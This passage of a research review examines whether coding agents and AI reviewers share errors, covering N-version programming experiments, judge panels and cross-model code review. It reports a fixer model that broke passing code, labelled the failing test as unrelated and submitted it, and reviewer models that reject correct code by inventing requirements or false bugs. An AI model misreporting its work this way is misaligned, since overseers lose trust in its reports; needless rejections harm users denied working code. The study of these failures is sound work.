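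For coding agents, running the same model twice with the same instructions repeats one method, so on average the two runs can't do better than they would if their failures were independent. Running tests is a different method. Danjou tells each reviewer to break a change in a different way, to try to get different methods out of one model. Experiments are needed to show whether this works, and whether models from different companies tend to miss different bugs. The early evidence isn't encouraging. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs by different agents failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

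### How many opinions a panel is worth

A common way to describe shared errors is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. If n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the reviewers make the same errors. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent reviewers. Adding reviewers can never raise the effective number above 1 / ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

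The formula comes from survey statistics, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to Kish (1965). Averaging n independent judgements divides their variance by n, but a correlation of ρ between judgements makes the variance of the average 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger. The effective number is how many independent judgements it would take for their average to vary as much as the panel's.

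The effective number is therefore useful for deciding how much to trust an average score, but it doesn't give the chance that every reviewer misses a bug. In the table at the start of this section, the invisible bugs and the smoothly varying bugs both give a correlation of 4/9 between reviewers, so ten reviewers have an effective number of 2. Two independent reviewers would both miss 4% of bugs. The ten correlated reviewers all miss 10% of bugs in the invisible case and 2.4% in the smoothly varying case, so treating the effective number as a count of independent reviewers could underestimate or overestimate the chance that they all miss a bug.

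Kohli's own results show the same problem. He asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and each was wrong on about a third of 1,000 items. The nine models were estimated to be equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with about 86 expected if about two independent judges really could replace them, and fewer than one if all nine were independent.

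Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number of judges doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote either. In one of their tests, models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an effective number of only 1.41, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven models had an effective number of 3.83 but was right 91.5% of the time, because it included much weaker models. The researchers also found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

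A team that wants to know how many bugs will get through should count the bugs that all its reviewers miss. The average correlation between reviewers' errors can at most indicate that a calculation assuming independent errors underestimates that number.

### Tasks that the fixer can't repair

An average repair rate can conceal tasks with a repair rate of zero, which the fixer can't repair in any number of rounds. If the fixer never breaks correct code, these tasks only keep accuracy from reaching 100%. If it sometimes does, they can make the final accuracy much lower than the repair loop formula predicts. The earlier example had a retention rate of 0.95, a repair rate of 0.40 and a starting accuracy of 70%, which gave a predicted limit of 88.9%. Suppose the repair rate of 0.40 is an average over two equally large groups of tasks, one with a rate of 0.80 and one with a rate of zero, and that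 both groups start at 70% accuracy.

After one round the overall accuracy is 78.5%, as the formula predicts. In the second round it falls to 78.4%, although the formula predicts a rise to 83.2%. Accuracy in the first group approaches 94.1%, but in the second group the fixer breaks 5% of the remaining correct programs in each round and never repairs any. After ten rounds the overall accuracy is 68%, lower than at the start, and it eventually approaches 47%.

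A fixer might behave this way if it consistently misread a task, because it would regard some correct programs as wrong and could never recognise what a correct one needed. A rule that stops the fixer from replacing working code would prevent the decline, but it would not help with the tasks that the fixer misunderstands.

### An argument from information theory

In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) argues mathematically for combining checkers. The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much a set of reports reduces uncertainty about whether the code has a bug. One theorem states that several informative checkers together provide more information than any one of them. Another states that each added checker contributes no more than the one before if the team adds the best checkers first. Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns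 submodularity.

Both theorems assume conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the code has a bug, one checker's report doesn't change the probability of another's. Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests that this assumption is usually false, because we can know that code has a bug without knowing which one. If some bugs are harder to find than others, a miss by the first checker makes it more likely that the bug is a hard one, and so that the second checker will miss it too. Littlewood and colleagues make the weaker assumption that checkers are independent for each particular bug, which allows some bugs to be harder than others.

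Even if the assumption holds, the first theorem shows only that another report can never reduce the available information, because a team can always ignore it. This is also true when the checkers are correlated. But the information may never be complete. If there are some bugs that no reviewer can detect, the code could still contain one after a thousand reviewers approve it.

Rajan tested the argument with a system of four "agents" that look for logic errors, security holes, slow code and poor style. The agents are static analysers, which apply fixed rules to code without running it, rather than language models. The correlations between their scores were low, from 0.05 to 0.25, but Rajan measured them over correct and faulty code together. He acknowledges that this can't confirm conditional independence, which requires separate measurements for correct code and for faulty code. The analysers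 also look for different things by design, so the figures don't show how correlated the scores of several language models reviewing the same change would be.

The results don't clearly favour using all four analysers. Rajan tried every combination on 29 pieces of code and reports that accuracy rose from 32.8% with one analyser to 72.4% with four. But 32.8% is the average of the four analysers' individual scores. The one for logic errors scored 75.9% on its own, and the others scored about 20% or less. The best pair, logic and speed, scored 79.3%. The logic analyser gave 22 correct verdicts, all four together gave 21 and the best pair gave 23, so the differences could easily be chance.

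The analysers had low correlation but didn't complement each other. The speed and style analysers caught no bugs when they ran alone. The full system caught slightly fewer bugs than the logic analyser alone and raised just as many false alarms. The extra reports couldn't have reduced the information available, so the rule that combined them into a verdict must have caused the drop in bugs caught.

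## Experiments on whether programs and models make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why separately written programs might fail together, but only experiments can show how often real ones do. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write the same program without discussing it with one another. They collected 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

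The program is part of a simple missile defence system. It receives up to 100 points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three points lie on a straight line. It combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students. Every finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

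Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. For each input a program produced 241 yes-or-no results, and it failed if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on only about 127 inputs. The actual number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance can't explain the difference.

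Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of these cases. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and all 37 inputs were among the 231. Programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs, however. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times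 for this reason, but the fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee modelled as one explanation. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, which would leave a disproportionate number of shared faults after testing. In a pipeline of agents, each layer would then leave the next one faults that are harder to catch.

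### Objections to the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the result.

The critics blamed the faults on a casual development process and said a more rigorous one would have removed most of them. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in one of the critics' experiments failed on 27%, though that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended. Its 20 programs did not fail independently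 either.

The critics also reported that their own programmers rarely made identical mistakes. In one study they removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair was identical. Rare identical faults don't show that programs rarely fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined how this had happened in their experiment. The critics' study did not report how often programs failed together. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

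Another objection was about what counts as a failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, the vote produces no majority instead of a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system hasn't done its job, which is reasonable for an interceptor. In software still in development, though, the disagreement is useful because it helps the team find faults.

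The experiment's small scale is a more lasting weakness. It used one specification, students, and programs of a few hundred lines. Knight and Leveson said from the start that the result might not extend to other programs. But they noted that faults in the program of a participant with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures on the same inputs as faults in the program of a student with no such experience.

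### The same task for coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes a repeat of the experiment with the original specification, a screening of 200 random tests and a main test of a million random inputs. The researchers used 23 models in five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model tried to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts never produced the required file, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers in the screening. The other 48 programs went on to the main test.

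Of these programs, 27 never failed, and the other 21 often failed together. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is much lower than the ratio of about ten in 1986, but it is distorted by one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. That program's failures would coincide with other programs' failures about 85 times by chance alone. Without it, only about 30 coincidences would be expected, and at least 419 of the observed ones would remain.

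The 21 programs with failures form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This count is possible only if 16 programs shared one set of failures and two others shared another. Using a different tool or language made little difference. When compared by tool, the failures were identical in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool and in 87 of 158 pairs from different tools.

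Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The circumcircle can be much larger when the points form a wide, flat triangle. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

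The published figures imply that each of the 16 programs failed on 419 of the million inputs. A program that fails this rarely has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the screening was unlikely to catch the fault. One test with a suitable flat triangle would have exposed it in all 16 programs.

The researchers trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is fair for a smaller group of failures, where the specification left open how to measure an angle. It is less convincing for the circle mistake, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer and these programs got it wrong. Knight and Leveson also thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. A clearer specification would therefore not necessarily prevent such mistakes.

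### How much voting helped

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. No failures occurred in 68% of the groups, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

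Most of this gain comes from outvoting the one very bad program, which accounts for 56% of the roughly 18,600 failures across all 48 programs. The other 47 failed 173 times on average, so voting improved on them by only about a quarter. Voting did not remove the shared fault, because any two programs with the circle mistake outvote a correct third one, and about a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the 16 programs with that mistake. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

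The 1986 experiment also had one very bad program, which accounted for 51% of all failures. Knight and Leveson published counts detailed enough to calculate how well groups of three programs would have done. The failure counts below are per million inputs.

| | Students' programs (1986) | Agents' programs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Mean failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
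| The same without the worst program | 358 | 173 |
| Mean failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents wrote better programs on average, but the students' programs did better in groups of three. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of 19, or about 10 if the worst program is left out of the starting average. It cut the agents' failures by a factor of 3, or about 1.3 on the same basis. This is probably because the students made more varied mistakes. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different reference programs and different random inputs. Many of the agents also ran closely related models, including five versions of Claude.

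Larger panels would have done better in both experiments. No more than eight of the 27 students' programs ever failed on the same input, and only 21 of the 48 agents' programs failed at all. Correct programs were therefore always in the majority, so a vote among all the programs in either experiment would have been right every time.

A team could also treat any disagreement as an alarm instead of accepting the majority's answer. A group of three would then miss the circle mistake only if all three programs had it, which is true of about 3% of groups. But someone would have to work out which program was right after every disagreement, even when only one program had failed, and the worst one failed more than 10,000 times.

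The case for N-version programming never depended entirely on versions failing independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports that Les Hatton argued in a 1997 article, *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, that several versions can still bring useful gains when their failures are correlated. The students' results support him, since even a tenfold reduction in failures is valuable. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for extremely high reliability, but they did not say it should never be used. They also pointed out that almost nobody had compared it with spending the same money on better testing or formal verification of one program.

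Coding agents make extra versions much cheaper to produce, which strengthens Hatton's case, but they also make it easier to try several models and keep the best one. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the screening failed any of the million tests, so a team that happened to choose Codex would have gained nothing from voting. However, those tests needed a trusted reference program, which a team writing new software doesn't have.

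A program that handles a million test inputs correctly could still have a failure rate of about three in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't show that programs fail independently at the far lower failure rates that life-critical systems require.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Both experiments used the same specification, so their results may depend on its awkward geometry. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models wrote in five languages and received a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three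 basic tests, then simulated votes among three or five of the remaining programs for each problem.

The average reliability, the share of cases in which a program or vote passed every test for its problem, was 0.88 for single programs. It rose to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. To see how much shared failures had cost, Nogueira and colleagues calculated

redundancy effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected if failures were independent

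The effectiveness of voting was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. With five programs, independent failures would have raised reliability from 0.88 to roughly 0.95, and voting achieved less than half of that improvement. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness was only 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five.

The starting reliability figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that about 40% of all the programs, or 68% of those that survived the first screening, passed every test. The figures needn't match exactly, because reliability is averaged over problems, but the gap is large. The comparisons between groups are probably more trustworthy than the absolute levels.

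Mixing models reduced shared failures but did not give the highest reliability. Groups of five programs from one model had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, partly because the strongest models had more programs left after screening and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. As in Hossain and colleagues' panels of judges, the harm from weaker members can outweigh the benefit of variety.

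Changing the instructions, even to ask for an unconventional solution, had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. This suggests that prompting one model in different ways, as Danjou does with his reviewers, may not produce independent opinions, although instructions might affect reviewing code differently from writing it.

Nogueira and colleagues measured how far the overlap between two programs' failures exceeded the overlap expected by chance, in standard deviations. The average was 2.04 on typical inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This measure grows with the number of tests, and each problem had only about ten typical inputs, so 2.04 understates the overlap on those. Converted to ordinary correlations, the averages are about 0.7 and 0.8, so failures were strongly correlated even on typical inputs and only slightly more so on edge cases.

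The researchers also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, which involved working out how values on a grid were connected, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most had the same underlying fault, which was relying on overall quantities such as the grid's size instead of its actual layout. Comparing only which tests each program failed would therefore make the models' reasoning look more varied than it was.

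The study did not include the largest models available, and contest problems are much smaller than most software projects. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independent mistakes because their specifications are so clear. This is plausible for mistakes caused by misunderstanding the task, but a larger project might also give programs more ways to differ.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

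Researchers have also compared models' mistakes directly, usually with multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, Stanford's public comparison of models, they had answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions. The average pair chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On a similar leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

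Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. According to Kim and colleagues' statistical model for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure is about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

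Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

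This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it doesn't account for how confident each model is. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, corrects both problems by using the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their observed agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Chance agreement is calculated as if each model spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means their answers are more alike.

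Even if better models make more similar errors, they can share fewer errors in total. Suppose two weaker models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two stronger models are both wrong on the same 6% and give the same wrong answer on three quarters of those. The stronger pair's errors are more alike, but the two models share a wrong answer on 4.5% of all questions, compared with 10% for the weaker pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both effects by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one of them is wrong.

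Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. If a test has 30 such questions, they would make up a tenth of the shared errors for a pair of models that are both marked wrong on 300 questions, but half for a pair that are both marked wrong on 60. The better pair's errors would look more alike even if its real mistakes were no more similar. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points out that models favour options in certain positions. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline for deciding how much of the agreement comes from shared misconceptions.

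Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain all of the errors that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 after adjusting for a few extreme questions, and it was no higher within a model family than between families. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error only slightly. Averaging all 15 models did not reduce the overall bias, although it would have made it almost four times smaller if the models' biases had been independent.

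Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but identifying a correct model for each question would require the answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from different companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

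Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models shared fewer test failures with other models than weaker ones did, after adjusting for how many tests each program failed. Their manual inspection suggests that this is because weaker models often made the same simple errors, such as using a method that was too slow, while the strongest models avoided them. The multiple-choice studies cover far more models, but they measure which wrong answer a model chooses, while the programming study measures which tests a program fails. It is therefore unclear whether coding agents' mistakes will become more similar as the agents improve.

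### From writers to reviewers

Two agents that make the same mistake when writing code would not necessarily both miss it in a review. One program in the 1986 experiment passed the coordinates of three points to a function and used y[i] where it needed y[j]. A reviewer could notice the broken pattern without solving the geometry problem. The circle mistake is harder to catch by reading, because the code may compute the circumcircle correctly. A reviewer that also believes the circumcircle is the right circle will approve it. Running the program would not help unless the reviewer had another way to find the correct answer.

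Coincident failures are therefore a stronger warning that reviewers may miss the same bugs when the failures come from a shared misconception than when they come from slips in difficult code. Writers that fail on different inputs could still miss the same bug when reviewing code if, for example, none of them thought to check what happens when two tenants have the same user number.

Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that answers each question itself and marks another model's answer correct if the two match. The judge accepts every wrong answer it shares with the other model, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. This shows how large the effect of shared errors can be, but the effect is built into the design because the judge never evaluates the other model's answer on its merits.

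Goel and colleagues came closer to real reviewing by having nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. This is decent evidence that a judge is more lenient towards mistakes it would make itself. But the judges were fairly small, older models that assessed factual answers and could not run code.

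*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) states the same idea mathematically. If a model is more likely to accept an answer it already finds plausible, a source that makes the same errors as the model will mislead it more often than a source that makes as many errors at random. The argument is about a model that adopts another's answer, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve code could be vulnerable in the same way.

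None of this shows how often a reviewer misses the faults that a particular writer makes, which is the number a team would need. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) surveyed research on AI code review and found no study that had measured this directly for a writer and a reviewer working without outside checks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured how much reviewers' findings overlap. Of the planted errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52% when the same model did both, and between 37% and 46% when two different models did them. A different model therefore added somewhat more than a repeat review did, but these figures leave out the errors that neither reviewer found.

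## Experiments in which one agent reviews another's code

A reviewing agent is worth having only if its reviews fix more programs than they break. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* counted the programs fixed and broken when Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed their own drafts and the other's. The 116 tasks were medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The problems were published after both models' training cutoffs, so neither model could have memorised the solutions.

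The writer produced a complete Python program. The reviewer read the problem and the program, then returned either a revised version or, if it found nothing wrong, the original. The reviewer could not run any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct at the end | Repaired | Broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 83 (71.6%) | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
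| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | none | 106 (91.4%) | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Both reviewers improved GPT-5.5's drafts, by clearly more than chance would explain. Neither improved Claude's drafts, and GPT-5.5 made them worse, though that harm is only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The two mixed pairs produced 104 and 96 correct programs, which is not a statistically significant difference.

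On these tasks, no pair of writer and reviewer did better than Claude working alone. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts cost almost twice as much as having Claude write the programs itself, and produced two fewer correct programs.

Some of the repairs may have little to do with review. In one of Claude's 26 repairs, it only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program. The experiment also didn't test GPT-5.5 trying each problem again without review. A second attempt would succeed on some failed problems by luck, so part of the gain from GPT-5.5's self-review could come from having two tries.

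After reading some of the cases, the researchers suggest that helpful reviewers make small repairs while harmful ones rewrite the program. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with a different one that failed. But the examples support this idea only weakly. In the discussion, the researchers credit Claude with a small repair that, according to their list of cases, GPT-5.5 made while reviewing its own draft. One of GPT-5.5's harmful changes only deleted a safeguard, and one of its helpful changes replaced the whole method. The researchers also did not count how often each model rewrote a program.

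The instructions may have encouraged unnecessary changes, because they required the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and to output a whole program every time. The researchers suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether to intervene before it writes anything.

### What further rounds might do

The repair loop formula gives the share of drafts that would be correct in the long run if a pair's repair and retention rates stayed the same in every round. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing drafts, a repair rate of 78.8%, and left 78 of the 83 correct ones correct, a retention rate of 94.0%. It broke the other 6.0%, so the limit is 0.788 / (0.060 + 0.788), or about 93%.

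| Writer and reviewer | Repair rate | Retention rate | After one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 78.8% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 30.0% | 97.2% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 87.7% | 82.8% | 71.0% |

It is probably a coincidence that the last limit is almost the same as GPT-5.5's score when it works alone. If repeated review pulled programs down to the reviewer's own level, GPT-5.5's reviews of its own drafts would also have a limit near that score, but their limit is about 90%, far above it. The repair rate for Claude's drafts is also very uncertain, because only ten of them failed. GPT-5.5 repaired three of the ten. If it had repaired five, the limit for Claude's drafts would be 80%, and if it had repaired only one, the limit would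 be 45%.

The rates would probably change after the first round. After Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, 12 programs were wrong. Claude had failed to repair seven of these and had broken the other five. To keep its repair rate at 78.8%, it would have to fix nine or ten of the 12 in the next round, which seems unlikely given that it had just failed on all of them. Many of the programs would also contain Claude's own changes, and Claude repaired only three of the ten failing programs that it had written itself.

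The fall to 71% is doubtful for the same reason. Of the 20 programs that were wrong after GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, GPT-5.5 had broken 13. It repaired 64% of its own failing drafts when it reviewed them, so it might undo some of this damage in a second round, but it might also repeat whatever misunderstanding caused it. Finding out would require an experiment with several rounds.

### A separate fixer

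In many pipelines, the reviewer only writes comments and another agent changes the code. *How AI code review can make correct code worse*, an April 2026 report by the company Imbue, tested this arrangement on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. The tasks came from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, and qutebrowser, a web browser. A writer made the change, a reviewer commented on it, and a fixer responded to the comments. Each worked in a separate session and could not see the others' conversations.

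Review did not significantly change the mean score, and in more than 70% of trials the score stayed the same. The tests covered only part of what a developer would care about, so they could miss useful changes. In one task, the reviewer noticed that the program repeated its setup every time someone asked for version information. The fixer corrected this, but no test measured it. Review did raise the score in another task, where the writer's code passed 22 of 23 tests and every fixer that received the reviewer's comments got it to pass all 23.

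Correct code sometimes got worse after review. In one case, Claude Opus had fixed a bug in how qutebrowser reads colours, and its change passed every test. A reviewer called Vet asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model that acted on the review, added them but also rewrote how the program rounded numbers. One of the existing tests then failed. Sonnet recorded the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

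The fixer failed here, since the reviewer's request was reasonable. An outside test had caught the fault, but nothing stopped Sonnet from overruling the test and submitting code that failed it.

To find out how often this happens, Imbue ran Vet on 15 changes that already passed all their tests. Vet commented on eight of them. Six comments asked for more tests, and two concerned possible errors in the code. The fixer made one of the 15 changes worse. One failure is too few to estimate a damage rate, but the results show that a comment on correct code usually does no harm.

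Longer review comments led Sonnet to change more code. In some trials the fixer received the full review of more than 6,000 characters, and in others it received only a summary of under 1,000. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after a full review and 19 after a summary, while Opus changed 11 and 9 respectively. In one Ansible task, Sonnet changed four lines after reading the summary, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. After reading the full review, it changed 113 lines in eight files, and the code passed only 8 tests. Imbue thinks the extra explanation gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own solution.

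The original instructions told the fixer to fix the issues in the review. When new instructions let it skip anything it wasn't confident about, Sonnet's changes became smaller and its worst failures disappeared. The exact wording of the new instructions made little difference, and Opus behaved much as before. Permission to skip may leave some real bugs unrepaired, but it is probably still worthwhile when most of the code is already correct.

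### Refusing correct code

When a reviewer objects to correct code, the agent that tries to fix it may break it. Jin and Chen measured how often five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly object to correct code. They showed each model a correct and a faulty program for every task in three collections of short programming tasks. The models could not run the programs. They rejected between 22.5% and 91.9% of the correct programs, depending on the model, the tasks and the instructions.

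The instructions had a particularly large effect on GPT-4o. On one collection, it rejected 26% of correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 59% when also asked to explain its answer, and 73% when asked for both an explanation and a corrected version. On the largest collection, asking for both reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

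The same instructions made the other models stricter too, though usually by less. But asking Mistral Small for only an explanation made it reject fewer correct programs on all three collections. Asking for a correction seems to imply that the program contains an error.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 of these refusals. In 48%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the model invented a requirement. The rest included imagined errors at the limits of a range and misreadings of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. An agent that receives such a review could waste effort looking for a fault that does not exist.

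Most of these models are now old, and a refusal of correct code matters less if the fixer ignores it or makes a harmless change. Vet commented on more than half of the correct changes in Imbue's trial, but only one of them got worse. GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's correct drafts and Claude broke 6% of GPT-5.5's, both well below the refusal rates that Jin and Chen found. The share of correct code that a reviewer criticises is therefore a poor estimate of the share that a pipeline breaks, but a better guide to how much unnecessary work the fixer will receive.

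### Reviewing the same work again

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to test whether a second review finds errors that the first missed. The material was ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song compared a single review with three kinds of second review. In the first kind, the reviewer saw questions it had asked after the first round. In the second, it saw those questions and an author's answers. In the third, a new reviewer saw only the original material.

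| Average per piece | Planted errors found (of 5) | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 |
| Second review with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 |
| Second review by a fresh reviewer | 3.10 | 9.70 |

When the reviewer saw questions and answers, the second round produced about nine new false findings for every new planted error it found. In half of the 30 pieces of code, it found no new planted errors. In one piece, the first round had found three of the errors, and the second added seven findings, one of them genuine.

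Song argues that once the easy errors are gone, a reviewer in a later round is under pressure to report something and so invents problems. This could explain the rounds that asked for new errors, but not the results of the fresh reviewer, which did not know that anyone had reviewed the material before. A simpler explanation is that the two reviews found mostly the same real errors but reported many different false ones. Combining the reviews therefore nearly doubled the false findings while adding few real ones.

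The fresh reviewer's results also show how much two reviews by one model overlap. The first review found 53% of the planted errors. If the second had found the same share of the errors that the first missed, the two together would have found 78%. They found 62%, because the second review caught only about 18% of the remaining errors. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some errors are harder to find than others.

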